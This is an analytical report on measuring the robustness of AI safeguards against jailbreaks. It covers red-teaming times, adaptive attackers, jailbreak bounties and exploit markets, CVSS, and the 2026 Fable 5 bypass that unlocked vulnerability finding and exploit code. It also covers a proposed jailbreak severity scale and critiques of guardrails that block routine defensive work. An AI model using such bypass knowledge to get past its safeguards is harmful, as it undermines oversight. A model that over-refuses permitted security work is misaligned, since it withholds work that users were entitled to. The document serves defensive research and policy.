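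Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less serious ones. Developers could make such statements more useful by also reporting how many jailbreaks testers found at each lower severity level. Suppose testers find no universal jailbreak and 12 narrow ones in 1,000 hours. The zero gives only an upper bound on the rate of universal jailbreaks, whereas the 12 give an estimate of the rate of narrow ones, with a 95% range from about 6 to 21 per 1,000 hours. If equally skilled testers find two narrow jailbreaks in the next model in the same time, the developer has fair evidence of progress, even though testers found no universal jailbreak in either model.

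### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Testing with a fixed list of prompts can make safeguards look much stronger than they are against attackers who adapt. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports Anthropic's finding that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when nobody tried to evade them. Automated attackers that could adjust over 400 turns, and go back after a block, succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no success on more realistic ones.

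Like 0DIN's library of known jailbreaks, fixed tests tend to favour the newest model. To test Astra, OpenAI assembled prompts that attacking models had written to get past earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on them than Astra, and OpenAI said it expected this because of where the prompts came from. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training. This guards against Astra having only learned to recognise one attacker's style, but the prompts still came from attacks on older models. A fairer comparison would give an attacker the same time to develop new prompts against each model.

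SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested Astra's safeguards with a fixed set of requests. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. The safeguards therefore let through about half as many bad requests and blocked nearly five times as many harmless ones. A fixed test measures this trade-off well, which helps anyone deciding whether the change was worth it, but it doesn't show how long a determined attacker would need to get past the safeguards.

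OpenAI also tested Astra with adaptive attackers and plotted how often it held out as the number of attempts grew. The shape of this curve matters because very different situations can produce the same average success rate, such as 1% of all attempts. If every harmful request has a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt, only 37% of requests would still be safe after 100 attempts each. If instead 1% of requests always get through and the rest never do, 99% would still be safe. An attacker who wants one particular answer would much prefer the first situation, but trying each request only once cannot distinguish between the two.

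### What a 40-fold difference is worth

UK AISI's comparison of two models shows that red-teaming times have some value despite these problems. For both models, UK AISI attacked the same kind of safeguard, asked for the same kind of forbidden information and stopped when it had a universal jailbreak that worked about equally well. At $200 an hour for an expert, the cost of an attack would have risen from about $33 for one model to $1,400 for the other. A well-funded group could easily pay that, but many casual attackers would give up. UK AISI also expected a novice to need far longer than its own expert did. A longer search also gives the developer more suspicious messages to notice.

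The time red-teamers need to break a model's safeguards can also show which efforts strengthen them. UK AISI found hardly any relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance in a public attack competition (R² = 0.097, where 0 is no fit and 1 is a perfect fit), although more capable models might be expected to recognise attacks better. The strength of safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much work the developer had put into them. Developers would have little reason to do that work if tests could not distinguish well-defended models from poorly defended ones.

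UK AISI also argued that safeguards can be valuable without being permanent. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls over time, so dangerous abilities will eventually become cheap and hard to control. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay that point, giving governments and companies time to prepare. A safeguard that holds back most attackers for a year would help even if experts could break it in a day.

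UK AISI reported only one time for each model, so the figure of 40 is uncertain. If times to break vary as widely as a constant hazard implies, a ratio of 42 between two single times is compatible with a true ratio from 1.1 to about 1,600. The second model was almost certainly harder to break. Under the same assumption, if five separate teams had tested each model and the average times were the same, the range would be about 11 to 160. Experts' times may vary less than a constant hazard implies, which would narrow these ranges.

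### Ranking systems and forecasting their survival

Many of the errors in a time to break cancel out when the same team tests two systems and the results are compared. If outsiders work ten times more slowly than UK AISI because they lack inside information, and this applies equally to both models, then 10 minutes becomes 100 minutes, seven hours becomes 70 hours, and the ratio stays the same. But forecasting how long one model's safeguards will last requires knowing how fast outsiders will work, how many there will be and how many hours they will put in, and developers know none of these before launch.

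Suppose a model takes an expert seven hours to break, and outsiders work 100 times more slowly, so each would need an average of 700 hours. If 700 of them attack at the same time and success comes at a constant rate, the first break will take about an hour. If there are only seven, it will take about 100 hours. The expert's time is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to predict how long the model will last. For very large crowds, this calculation underestimates the time to the first break, because a jailbreak that takes several steps cannot appear faster than one person can work through them.

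Rankings can also be wrong when test conditions differ. UK AISI's six hours of red-teaming on GPT-5.5 focused on cyber misuse, while its seven hours on the unnamed model focused on biology, so they don't show which company had better safeguards. Even for the same two models, the ranking can change with the subject. Davies explained that a model may look very robust in its system card because the developer concentrated on a few kinds of misuse, but people on Twitter then quickly post toxic answers on other subjects.

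Which of two models takes longer to break can also depend on the kind of attacker. Suppose one model takes a person 5 hours to break by hand and an automated search 20 hours, while a second takes a person 10 hours and the search 2. A developer that used only human testers would rank the second model as safer, although the automated search could break it ten times faster than the first.

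## What exploit prices and bounties measure

Hours of expert work and hours of automated searching are hard to compare, but both cost money. Suppose an expert charges $200 an hour and an automated search costs $10 an hour. An attacker who can use either method will pick the cheaper one. A model that takes 5 hours to break by hand or 20 by automated search costs $200 to break, and one that takes 10 hours by hand or 2 by automated search costs $20.

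*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in it. A developer can estimate this cost without knowing attackers' methods by offering to buy attacks. If nobody will sell a working attack for $50,000, breaking the system probably costs at least about that much.

### Rewards as upper and lower bounds

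In Schechter's account, a developer sets a lower bound on the price of a new vulnerability by offering a fixed reward for each one and repairing them until the reports stop. By then, anyone who could find another for less than the reward has had a reason to do so. A sale sets an upper bound. If someone sells an exploit for $10,000, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price.

Schechter suggested that a company advertise both the unclaimed reward on its own product and the price it had paid for an exploit of a competitor's product. A trusted third party would confirm the purchase but keep the details from the competitor, which would otherwise fix the flaw. This would leave the competitor's customers exposed.

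The bounty paid for a flaw is a doubtful upper bound on what a criminal would have to pay for it when finders have motives other than money. Many people who report flaws to a software maker would refuse to sell them to a criminal. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but we can't infer from a report sent there that a criminal could get the same jailbreak for free.

A fixed reward is expensive if a product has many flaws that are easy to find, because the developer pays the full price for each. Schechter therefore proposed starting the reward low and raising it until somebody claims it. Ozment analysed this scheme as an auction, with an example in which the reward starts at $100, rises by $1 an hour and returns to $100 after each report, so it reaches $436 after 14 days without one. A finder who waits for more money risks losing the reward to another finder.

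The strength of that threat depends on how often people rediscover the same flaw. At $1 an hour, the reward rises by $8,760 a year. Waiting pays while this rise exceeds the expected loss, which is the hazard rate times the current reward. At RAND's rate of 0.145 a year, the finder should wait until the reward reaches about $60,000 (8,760/0.145), provided no other report resets it. That would take nearly seven years, so an unclaimed reward could mean that somebody has found a flaw and is waiting to report it. If a jailbreak lasts a month on average, the hazard rate is 12 a year and the finder should claim the reward at $730, after about 30 days. The auction may therefore work better for jailbreaks than for software flaws.

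Both the finder and the developer can cheat. A finder can report a flaw and then sell it to criminals before the patch is out. Ozment proposed withholding part of the reward if attacks appear before the patch. A developer can avoid paying by calling a report a duplicate or understating its severity, so Ozment wanted a third party to judge the reports and hold the reward money in advance.

Ozment also considered paying testers who find nothing, for example for 10,000 hours of failure-free testing. But the buyer can't tell whether the testers did the work, and a tester who does none can always charge less than an honest one. With a reward for finding a vulnerability, the buyer doesn't need to verify hours, though an unclaimed reward means little if nobody was searching.

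### How many hours a reward buys

If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, a $25,000 reward justifies searching for a jailbreak only if the expert expects to find one within 125 hours. An expert who expects to need 500 hours has no financial reason to try, so the reward may go unclaimed whether the model takes 500 hours to break or 50,000. Justifying a 1,000-hour search would take a $200,000 reward.

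How long an expert should spend looking for a jailbreak also depends on the chance of being paid. If the developer rejects half of all valid jailbreaks, a $25,000 reward justifies only about 63 hours of the expert's work. But Ozment noted that finders in different countries value their time differently. For someone who would work for $20 an hour, the full reward justifies 1,250 hours.

Ozment accepted that a developer will not hear about flaws that are worth more to an attacker, or on the black market, than the reward. An unclaimed $25,000 offer is therefore little evidence of whether a system would withstand an attacker who expects to make a million dollars. Attackers can also share or reuse what they find. Schechter pointed out that a system that costs $1,000 to break can safely protect $100 only if the attacker cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Someone who spends $25,000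 finding a jailbreak can recover that cost by selling it to 1,000 people for $25 each.

### Makers, brokers and governments

Software makers run bounty programmes to buy flaws in their own products so that they can fix them. Brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them, often to governments that want to break into phones or computers. These buyers want the flaws to stay secret. People in the trade call the government market grey, bounties white, and sales to criminals black.

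Brokers used to keep their prices private. In 2015 the broker Zerodium publicly offered $1 million for an attack on iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Fortune (2016) reported that Zerodium had since halved the offer and that a rival, Exodus, was offering the same reduced sum. A broker can cut its price because it already has the attacks its customers want, so the lower offers do not show that iPhones had become half as secure within a year.

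SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reported that Crowdfense, another broker, had raised its top offer from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024. The $9 million offer was for a zero-click full chain that arrives by text message. A full chain is a series of exploits that together take over a device, and a zero-click attack needs no action by the victim. SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* gave the 2024 offers for particular targets.

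| Buyer | Date | Target | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium | 2015 | iOS | $1 million |
| Zerodium and Exodus | 2016 | iOS | $500,000 |
| Crowdfense | 2019 | iOS or Android, full chain | Up to $3 million |
| Crowdfense | 2024 | iOS | $5 million to $7 million |
| Crowdfense | 2024 | Android | Up to $5 million |
| Crowdfense | 2024 | iMessage or WhatsApp | $3 million to $5 million |
| Crowdfense | 2024 | Safari | Up to $3.5 million |
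| Crowdfense | 2024 | Chrome | Up to $3 million |

The rise in prices for phone exploits may mean that phones have become harder to attack, but it could also reflect richer customers or stricter requirements for the exploits. The listed prices are also advertised maximums, and brokers may pay much less. Final customers pay different prices from those listed. One firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times the prices on Zerodium's list. Others told them that sellers often exaggerate their prices in public to push the market up.

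Most exploits sell for much less than the headline offers. Ablon and Bogart reported that most grey-market sales were between $50,000 and $100,000. On the black market, an Adobe Flash player exploit cost $30,000 to $50,000. Bounty platforms paid an average of $300 to $650 per flaw, but bounty programmes often ask for just a description of it, while governments and criminals want a reliable exploit.

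Demand also affects prices. Someone familiar with the trade told Ablon and Bogart that exploits for Tor Browser sold on the grey market for about 100 times what bounties paid for flaws in Firefox. Tor Browser is built on Firefox and shares most of its code. Part of the price difference comes from the cost of turning a flaw into a working exploit, but governments will also pay extra to identify people who use Tor to hide.

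Makers have raised their own offers. In October 2025 Apple doubled its maximum reward for attacks from wireless range to $1 million, according to Schneier on Security's *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (2025). A reader commented on the post that most bounty programmes find a way to pay about a tenth of what they advertise. That is one person's claim, but finders who believe it will discount the advertised reward.

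In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million for attacks on phones. The US government sanctioned it in February 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this was the first use of a 2022 law against trade secret theft. MeriTalk reported that Operation Zero had acquired at least eight hacking tools made exclusively for the US government. US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026) described the tools as stolen. The case shows another weakness in the lower bound, since a thief can sell an exploit for far less than it cost to develop.

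### What an exploit is worth to its buyer

Suppose an exploit is worth v a month to its buyer for as long as it works. It stops working at a constant hazard rate h, and the buyer discounts future benefits at a rate d. The expected benefit from a moment t months ahead is then worth v × e^(−(d+h)t) today, and adding this up over all future time gives a total value of

v / (d + h).

If v is $50,000 and d is zero, an exploit with RAND's mean lifetime of 6.9 years is worth about $4.1 million, and one that lasts a month on average is worth $50,000. The first is worth 83 times as much as the second, even though the buyer values both equally while they work and they may have been equally hard to find. With a discount rate of 20% a year, the long-lived exploit is worth about $1.7 million and the short-lived one about $49,000.

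The formula gives the most a buyer should pay, but the least a seller will accept depends on the cost of the work. Ablon and Bogart estimated the labour cost of an exploit at about $30,000, excluding failed searches. They assumed a salary of $150,000, overheads of 40%, and 37 working days to find the flaw and write the exploit. One team told them that each of its researchers completed about four exploits a year. At the same salary and overheads, that comes to $52,500 per exploit, including the cost of failed searches, which is close to the bottom of the usual grey-market range.

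Competition between sellers may keep many prices near the cost of developing the exploits. If an exploit sells for $100,000 and lasts 6.9 years on average, the price equals its full value only if the buyer gains about $1,200 a month from it. Buyers probably either gain more than that and keep the difference, or expect the exploit to stop working much sooner because the software's maker changes the code.

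AI may lower both the cost of developing an exploit and the exploit's value. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the security company XBOW used a publicly available model to build a three-flaw attack on Chrome in six days. The headline valued the attack at $250,000. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven AI models on one critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. None could find it in May 2026, but one found it for $43 in July, and by September the cost was $4. Xint, which sells automated security testing, knew the flaw existed, so these figures leave out the cost of searching code that has none. They still show how quickly an unclaimed reward can become outdated as a measure of difficulty.

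d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, called the future of the exploit market one of the most hotly debated topics in the field, amid stories of a glut of flaws found by AI. If others find flaws sooner, exploits also lose value. Bagnall's estimate of duplicate reports at Samba implied a hazard rate of perhaps 1.6 a year. At that rate, an exploit worth $50,000 a month has a total value of $375,000 instead of $4.1 million. A fall in prices could therefore mean that flaws have become cheaper to find, that exploits die sooner, or both.

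The formula does not apply to a buyer who needs an attack only once. For someone who wants a single answer about a weapon, a jailbreak that works for an hour is worth as much as one that works for a year.

### Rewards for jailbreaks

Anthropic's private bounty in 2024 offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Its public challenge in February 2025 offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight forbidden questions answered and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The company paid a total of $55,000 to the four people who got all eight answers. Another private Anthropic bounty, which opened in May 2025, offered up to $25,000. OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty for GPT-5 offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got all ten of its questions answered, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several jailbreaks.

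These sums are small compared with the price of an iPhone exploit, but jailbreaks may also last much less time. By the formula, a jailbreak that lasts a month and is worth $25,000 brings its owner as much per month as a software exploit that lasts 6.9 years and is worth about $2.1 million. Nobody has measured how long private jailbreaks last, so this comparison shows only that a low price doesn't necessarily mean a jailbreak is easy to find.

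The hours participants spent on the private bounty are stronger evidence than its unclaimed reward. At $200 an hour, $15,000 pays for 75 hours of expert work, but participants spent more than 3,000. In the public challenge, the $55,000 came to about $15 for each hour participants spent. Many probably worked for interest or reputation as well as money, or overestimated their chances. So the reward didn't measure what their work would have cost at professional rates.

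OpenAI and Anthropic also choose who may enter their biology bounties, and they judge the results themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave objected that entrants cannot see the criteria in advance, and that developers have a reason to understate serious findings because a successful jailbreak harms their reputation. Online commenters complained that entrants to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty had no recourse if the company rejected their work. At least one person with relevant skills was reluctant to sign the confidentiality agreement. Vetting is reasonable when the subject is biological weapons, but each of these terms makes people who could claim the reward less likely to try.

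Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that Anthropic has warned that a malicious finder may sell to criminals if legitimate channels don't pay well. The company's unpaid cyber programme offers such a person only credit, so readers could infer very little about the cost of breaking Fable 5 from a lack of reports to it.

0DIN sells access to the jailbreaks it buys. In October 2026, its *Public Disclosures* page listed 92 public reports and 795 hidden ones, and 0DIN offered customers "hundreds of days of early access". The entries include severity ratings but no prices. Even if 0DIN published its subscription price, readers could not work out the price of a single jailbreak from it, because customers buy access to the whole collection and 0DIN can sell the same report many times. Most of a subscription's value may also come from helping customers test their own products, and old jailbreaks can still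 be useful for that.

### Underground sales

Evidence from criminal markets consists mostly of advertisements and boasts. The security company ZeroFox published *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) a week after Fable 5's release. The report quotes a forum user who said that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram. A seller there claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all major models, including Opus 4.8, but gave no prices. ZeroFox found no offers on Telegram for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

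Within a day of Fable 5's release, a user of another forum claimed to have got around its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The user gave the method away for free, with a demonstration. The zero price does not show that Fable 5 cost nothing to break, because the user may have wanted a reputation, or the method may not have got past the classifiers that block the most harmful requests. ZeroFox did not report testing the method.

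Buyers have good reason to distrust such offers. Ozment illustrates the problem using the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market in which good cars are worth $2,000 and bad ones $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart refuse to pay $2,000, so owners of good cars stop selling, and eventually only bad cars are left, selling for $1,000. Jailbreak sellers face the same distrust. Showing the buyer the prompt gives away the product, and showing only the answers proves little, because the seller could have written them. Low prices on Telegram may therefore reflect fraud more than weak safeguards.

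Researchers could learn more by watching actual sales. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a prominent Russian cybercrime market and, as a member, could see the full range of attack services on offer and watch trades directly. A similar study of jailbreaks could record what buyers paid, whether the prompts worked and how soon they stopped working. It would still miss private deals and attackers who find their own jailbreaks.

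### Prices in a robustness claim

Current jailbreak prices can support only weak claims. The publicly visible trade is small, the largest advertised rewards justify little more than three weeks of one expert's time, and many capable people cannot or will not enter the private programmes. A developer that reported that nobody had claimed its $25,000 reward would tell readers less than one that published its testers' hours, skills and access.

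The rewards also cover only some of the jailbreaks that matter. Biology bounties mostly pay for universal jailbreaks, but a buyer who needs one answer can use a narrow one, which may take far less time to find. If a universal jailbreak takes 500 hours and a narrow one takes 5, the reward for the universal one can stay unclaimed for years while the buyer gets the answer for $1,000 of expert time. A developer could offer separate rewards for a single dangerous answer, for help with a complete task and for a universal jailbreak, and report the price at which people claimed each.

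A more informative offer would be open to anyone who passed a basic identity check and last as long as the model was on sale. An independent body would hold the money and judge entries against published criteria. The developer could then say, for example, "from March to September, a $200,000 reward for a universal jailbreak of this model went unclaimed". If experts value their time at $200 an hour, that would be evidence that no eligible expert who knew of the offer expected to succeed within about 1,000 hours. It would not guarantee that the model could withstand a better-funded attacker or a cheaper tool released in October.

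The offer could be costly, because UK AISI has repeatedly found universal jailbreaks within hours, although it had inside information. If outsiders found 30 distinct jailbreaks, a fixed reward of $200,000 each would cost the developer $6 million. Starting at $5,000 and raising the reward only when reports stopped would cost much less. It would also produce prices that the developer could compare across models. Suppose people readily sold jailbreaks of one model for $5,000, but nobody sold a jailbreak of its successor until the reward reached $80,000. If the terms were the same and the publicity similar, the successor would very probably be harder to break.

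## How serious a bypass is: severity scores and the Fable 5 dispute

A developer that pays more for a universal jailbreak than for a single dangerous answer is already judging severity. Counts and lifetimes of jailbreaks don't measure it. Suppose testers report 20 jailbreaks of one model and two of another. The first model may be safer if all 20 produce only textbook material and one of the other two helps an expert write a working exploit. Similarly, a jailbreak that works for a year may matter less than one that works for a week.

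Severity matters partly because developers probably can't remove every jailbreak and have to decide which ones to fix first. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, describes a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, published the proof in June 2026. Like Spring's argument about software, it doesn't show how hard the remaining flaws are to find or how much harm they would do.

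### How CVSS rates software flaws

Software companies usually describe severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a number from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with how much damage an attacker can do. An assessor chooses a level for each factor, and each level has a fixed weight. For a flaw that affects only the component it sits in,

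exploitability = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user action,

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)].

The exploitability weights depend on whether the attack works over the internet, how complicated it is, whether it requires an account, and whether a victim has to do something such as open a file. C, I and A are the weights for how much the attacker can read, alter and shut down, and each is at most 0.56. If the impact is above zero, the score is the sum of the impact and exploitability results, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

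A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take control of a machine, with no account and no action by a victim, scores 9.8, based on an exploitability of 3.89 (8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85) and an impact of 5.87. If the attacker can succeed only when a user opens a malicious file on the machine, exploitability falls to 1.83 and the score to 7.8.

The base score doesn't depend on how many people run the software or whether anyone is attacking it. Heartbleed, which exposed the memory of a large share of the web's servers, scores 7.5 because attackers could read data but not alter it or shut the server down. A flaw that let attackers take full control would score 9.8 even if the program had only 40 users. CVSS has optional metrics for these factors, but many organisations have used the base score alone to decide what to fix.

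Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A newer system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Organisations that used its third version could cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. However, the system doesn't account for how much an organisation depends on the affected machine. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision framework called SSVC.

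### Nineteen days without Fable 5

There was no common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks in June 2026, when one led the US government to restrict a commercial AI model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. It also began requiring 30-day retention of customer data so that it could investigate jailbreaks. According to ITPro, Anthropic said at launch that neither the 1,000-hour bounty nor outside red-teaming organisations had found a universal jailbreak.

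Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, bypassed some of the safeguards, and their report reached the government. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alarmed the administration. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says researchers at several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model too. It also says the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

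On 12 June at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model.

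The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards. Resilient Cyber wrote that CAISI had verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic said only that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

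### What the bypass unlocked

With the bypass, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, wrote code showing how to exploit it. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on such "proofs of concept". Attackers can build on this kind of code, and security teams use it to confirm that a flaw is real.

RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, reported that the government saw the jailbreak as a route to Mythos 5 that threatened national security, and that the White House worried about China's access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a broad enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would give any customer abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations. The dispute was about whether this jailbreak came close to giving customers those abilities.

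Anthropic argued that it did not. In its tests, the company found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

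It is weaker evidence about what the technique could have done with harder material. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She explained in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code with planted flaws. If a small model can handle the same exercise, the exercise cannot show whether the bypass also gives access to Fable 5's stronger abilities. Testing that would require trying the technique on flaws that only a model as strong as Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no such abilities, but its published account describes no test of this kind.

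Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case inside its safety margin, where it blocks requests that are probably harmless. That description fits the exploit demonstration less clearly, because Anthropic's own policy lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. The claim that the bypass was minor therefore depends mainly on the comparison with weaker models.

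Moussouris went further than Anthropic and argued that the researchers had not bypassed a guardrail, because they had asked for work that defenders do every day. They had also needed several manual steps to turn the output into test scripts. Fortune (2026) reported that Moussouris found the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Moussouris predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. Anthropic later blocked the technique in nearly all cases, but the fix caused extra false alarms, which supports the prediction that the model would become worse for defence. In a later post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

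Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter against the restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Moussouris, who signed it, acknowledged that the other signatories had not read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore evidence of what experts thought of the policy, but it shows little about how serious the bypass was. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned the government's motives, given what he called its open hostility towards Anthropic.

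CNAS concentrated on how the government had reached its decision and did not take a side on severity. It proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for such reports. Officials would reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models, judge its severity and choose a response to match. The mildest response would be a patch, and stronger ones would restrict the model to users with verified identities or cut off public access. With this process, the government could have made the comparison with weaker models before it issued its order. Anthropic published its own full comparison 18 days after the order.

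### Why the launch claim and the bypass were compatible

Anthropic had claimed that testers found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon's researchers found a narrow one, which doesn't contradict that claim. The 11 old jailbreaks that 0DIN reported on the model's first day don't either, unless one of them was universal.

The claim implies little about narrow jailbreaks. Suppose attackers find a narrow jailbreak every 10 hours on average and a universal one every 10,000. In 1,000 hours of testing, they would find about 100 narrow jailbreaks and have a 90% chance of finding no universal one (e^(−0.1)). If they found none, the developer could truthfully announce 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. If 5,000 customers each attacked the model for two hours after launch, they would find about 1,000 more narrow jailbreaks. At these rates, a narrow jailbreak within three days would be unsurprising.

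UK AISI's work before launch is a harder case. CNAS notes that UK AISI's testers took only days to extend their single-question jailbreak to multi-step tasks. Anthropic still did not count it as universal, because it was unreliable on long tasks. The launch claim therefore depended on how reliable a jailbreak must be to count as universal, as well as on how many tasks it covers.

Anthropic had warned that narrow jailbreaks were likely. But officials who read only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak could not tell whether Amazon's finding was one of hundreds or the first serious failure. If Anthropic had published how many narrow jailbreaks its testers found and what the worst ones unlocked, officials could have compared Amazon's finding with them.

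### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

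| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI models it takes to use a known technique | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
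| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

The quality of the answers affects capability gain. If a jailbroken model produces 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can tell which three are real, the attacker still needs that expertise, so the score falls.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the level if the total seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it. They may raise it for a single very harmful result, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow and unreliable. They may also raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous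 when combined with another. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the examples at the two ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by the same factor. If every point tripled the risk, three more points would multiply it by 27, whichever axes they came from. The special rule for capability gain fits this reading, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk however many people can use it. But nobody has shown that a point on one axis raises the risk as much as a point on another. A jailbreak that loses a point for capability gain and gains one for discoverability keeps the same total, even though one version might be much more dangerous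 to its likely victims.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. The government could reply that the test material was too easy to reveal the gain. Because the two sides disagreed about the facts behind the capability-gain score, the scale would not have settled the dispute, but it would have shown them which experiment to run.

The bypass also shows that the rule for discoverability is ambiguous. A technique scores zero if a trusted finder keeps it secret, but gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it is effectively public. An easy technique that a trusted partner reports in confidence fits both descriptions. How serious such a technique is depends on how soon somebody else will find it. This is again the rediscovery rate, which nobody has measured for jailbreaks.

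### Log4Shell, before and after

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Java software Log4j. The flaw became public in December 2021. In two of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds it at that time, when no other tool could, and assessors would treat the jailbreak as serious. In a third example, a jailbroken model does the same thing today, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

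Log4Shell's own CVSS base score has stayed at 10.0 as scanners improved. A server that still runs the old version of Log4j is as easy to take over as ever, perhaps easier, because anybody can download an exploit. CJS, by contrast, measures how much a jailbroken model adds to what attackers already have, and that contribution shrinks as public tools improve.

A jailbreak can therefore lose its severity before anybody fixes it. Suppose a jailbreak unlocks something that only one closed model can do, and an open-weight model catches up six months later, which is within the range UK AISI measured. If the developer takes eight months to fix the jailbreak, it is serious for only the first six. Severity can also rise, because a secret technique gets a higher score for discoverability once somebody publishes it. A study of jailbreak lifetimes should record both changes by rescoring each jailbreak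 at regular intervals.

If assessors measure a jailbreak's severity against what is already available, one company's weak safeguards can lower the severity scores of jailbreaks of other companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the tests by Timm and colleagues, estimates that an attacker could break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, so assessors might count what a jailbroken Grok can do as already available. This approach may fairly measure the extra harm from any single jailbreak. But if two companies' models can both be jailbroken to do the same dangerous task, each company could point to the other's model and rate its own jailbreak as harmless, and neither would hurry to fix it.

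### Other scales and the use of CJS since July

Other organisations weigh similar factors differently.

| Scale | What it rates | Main factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 base score | Software flaws | Ease of attack, damage | 0 to 10 |
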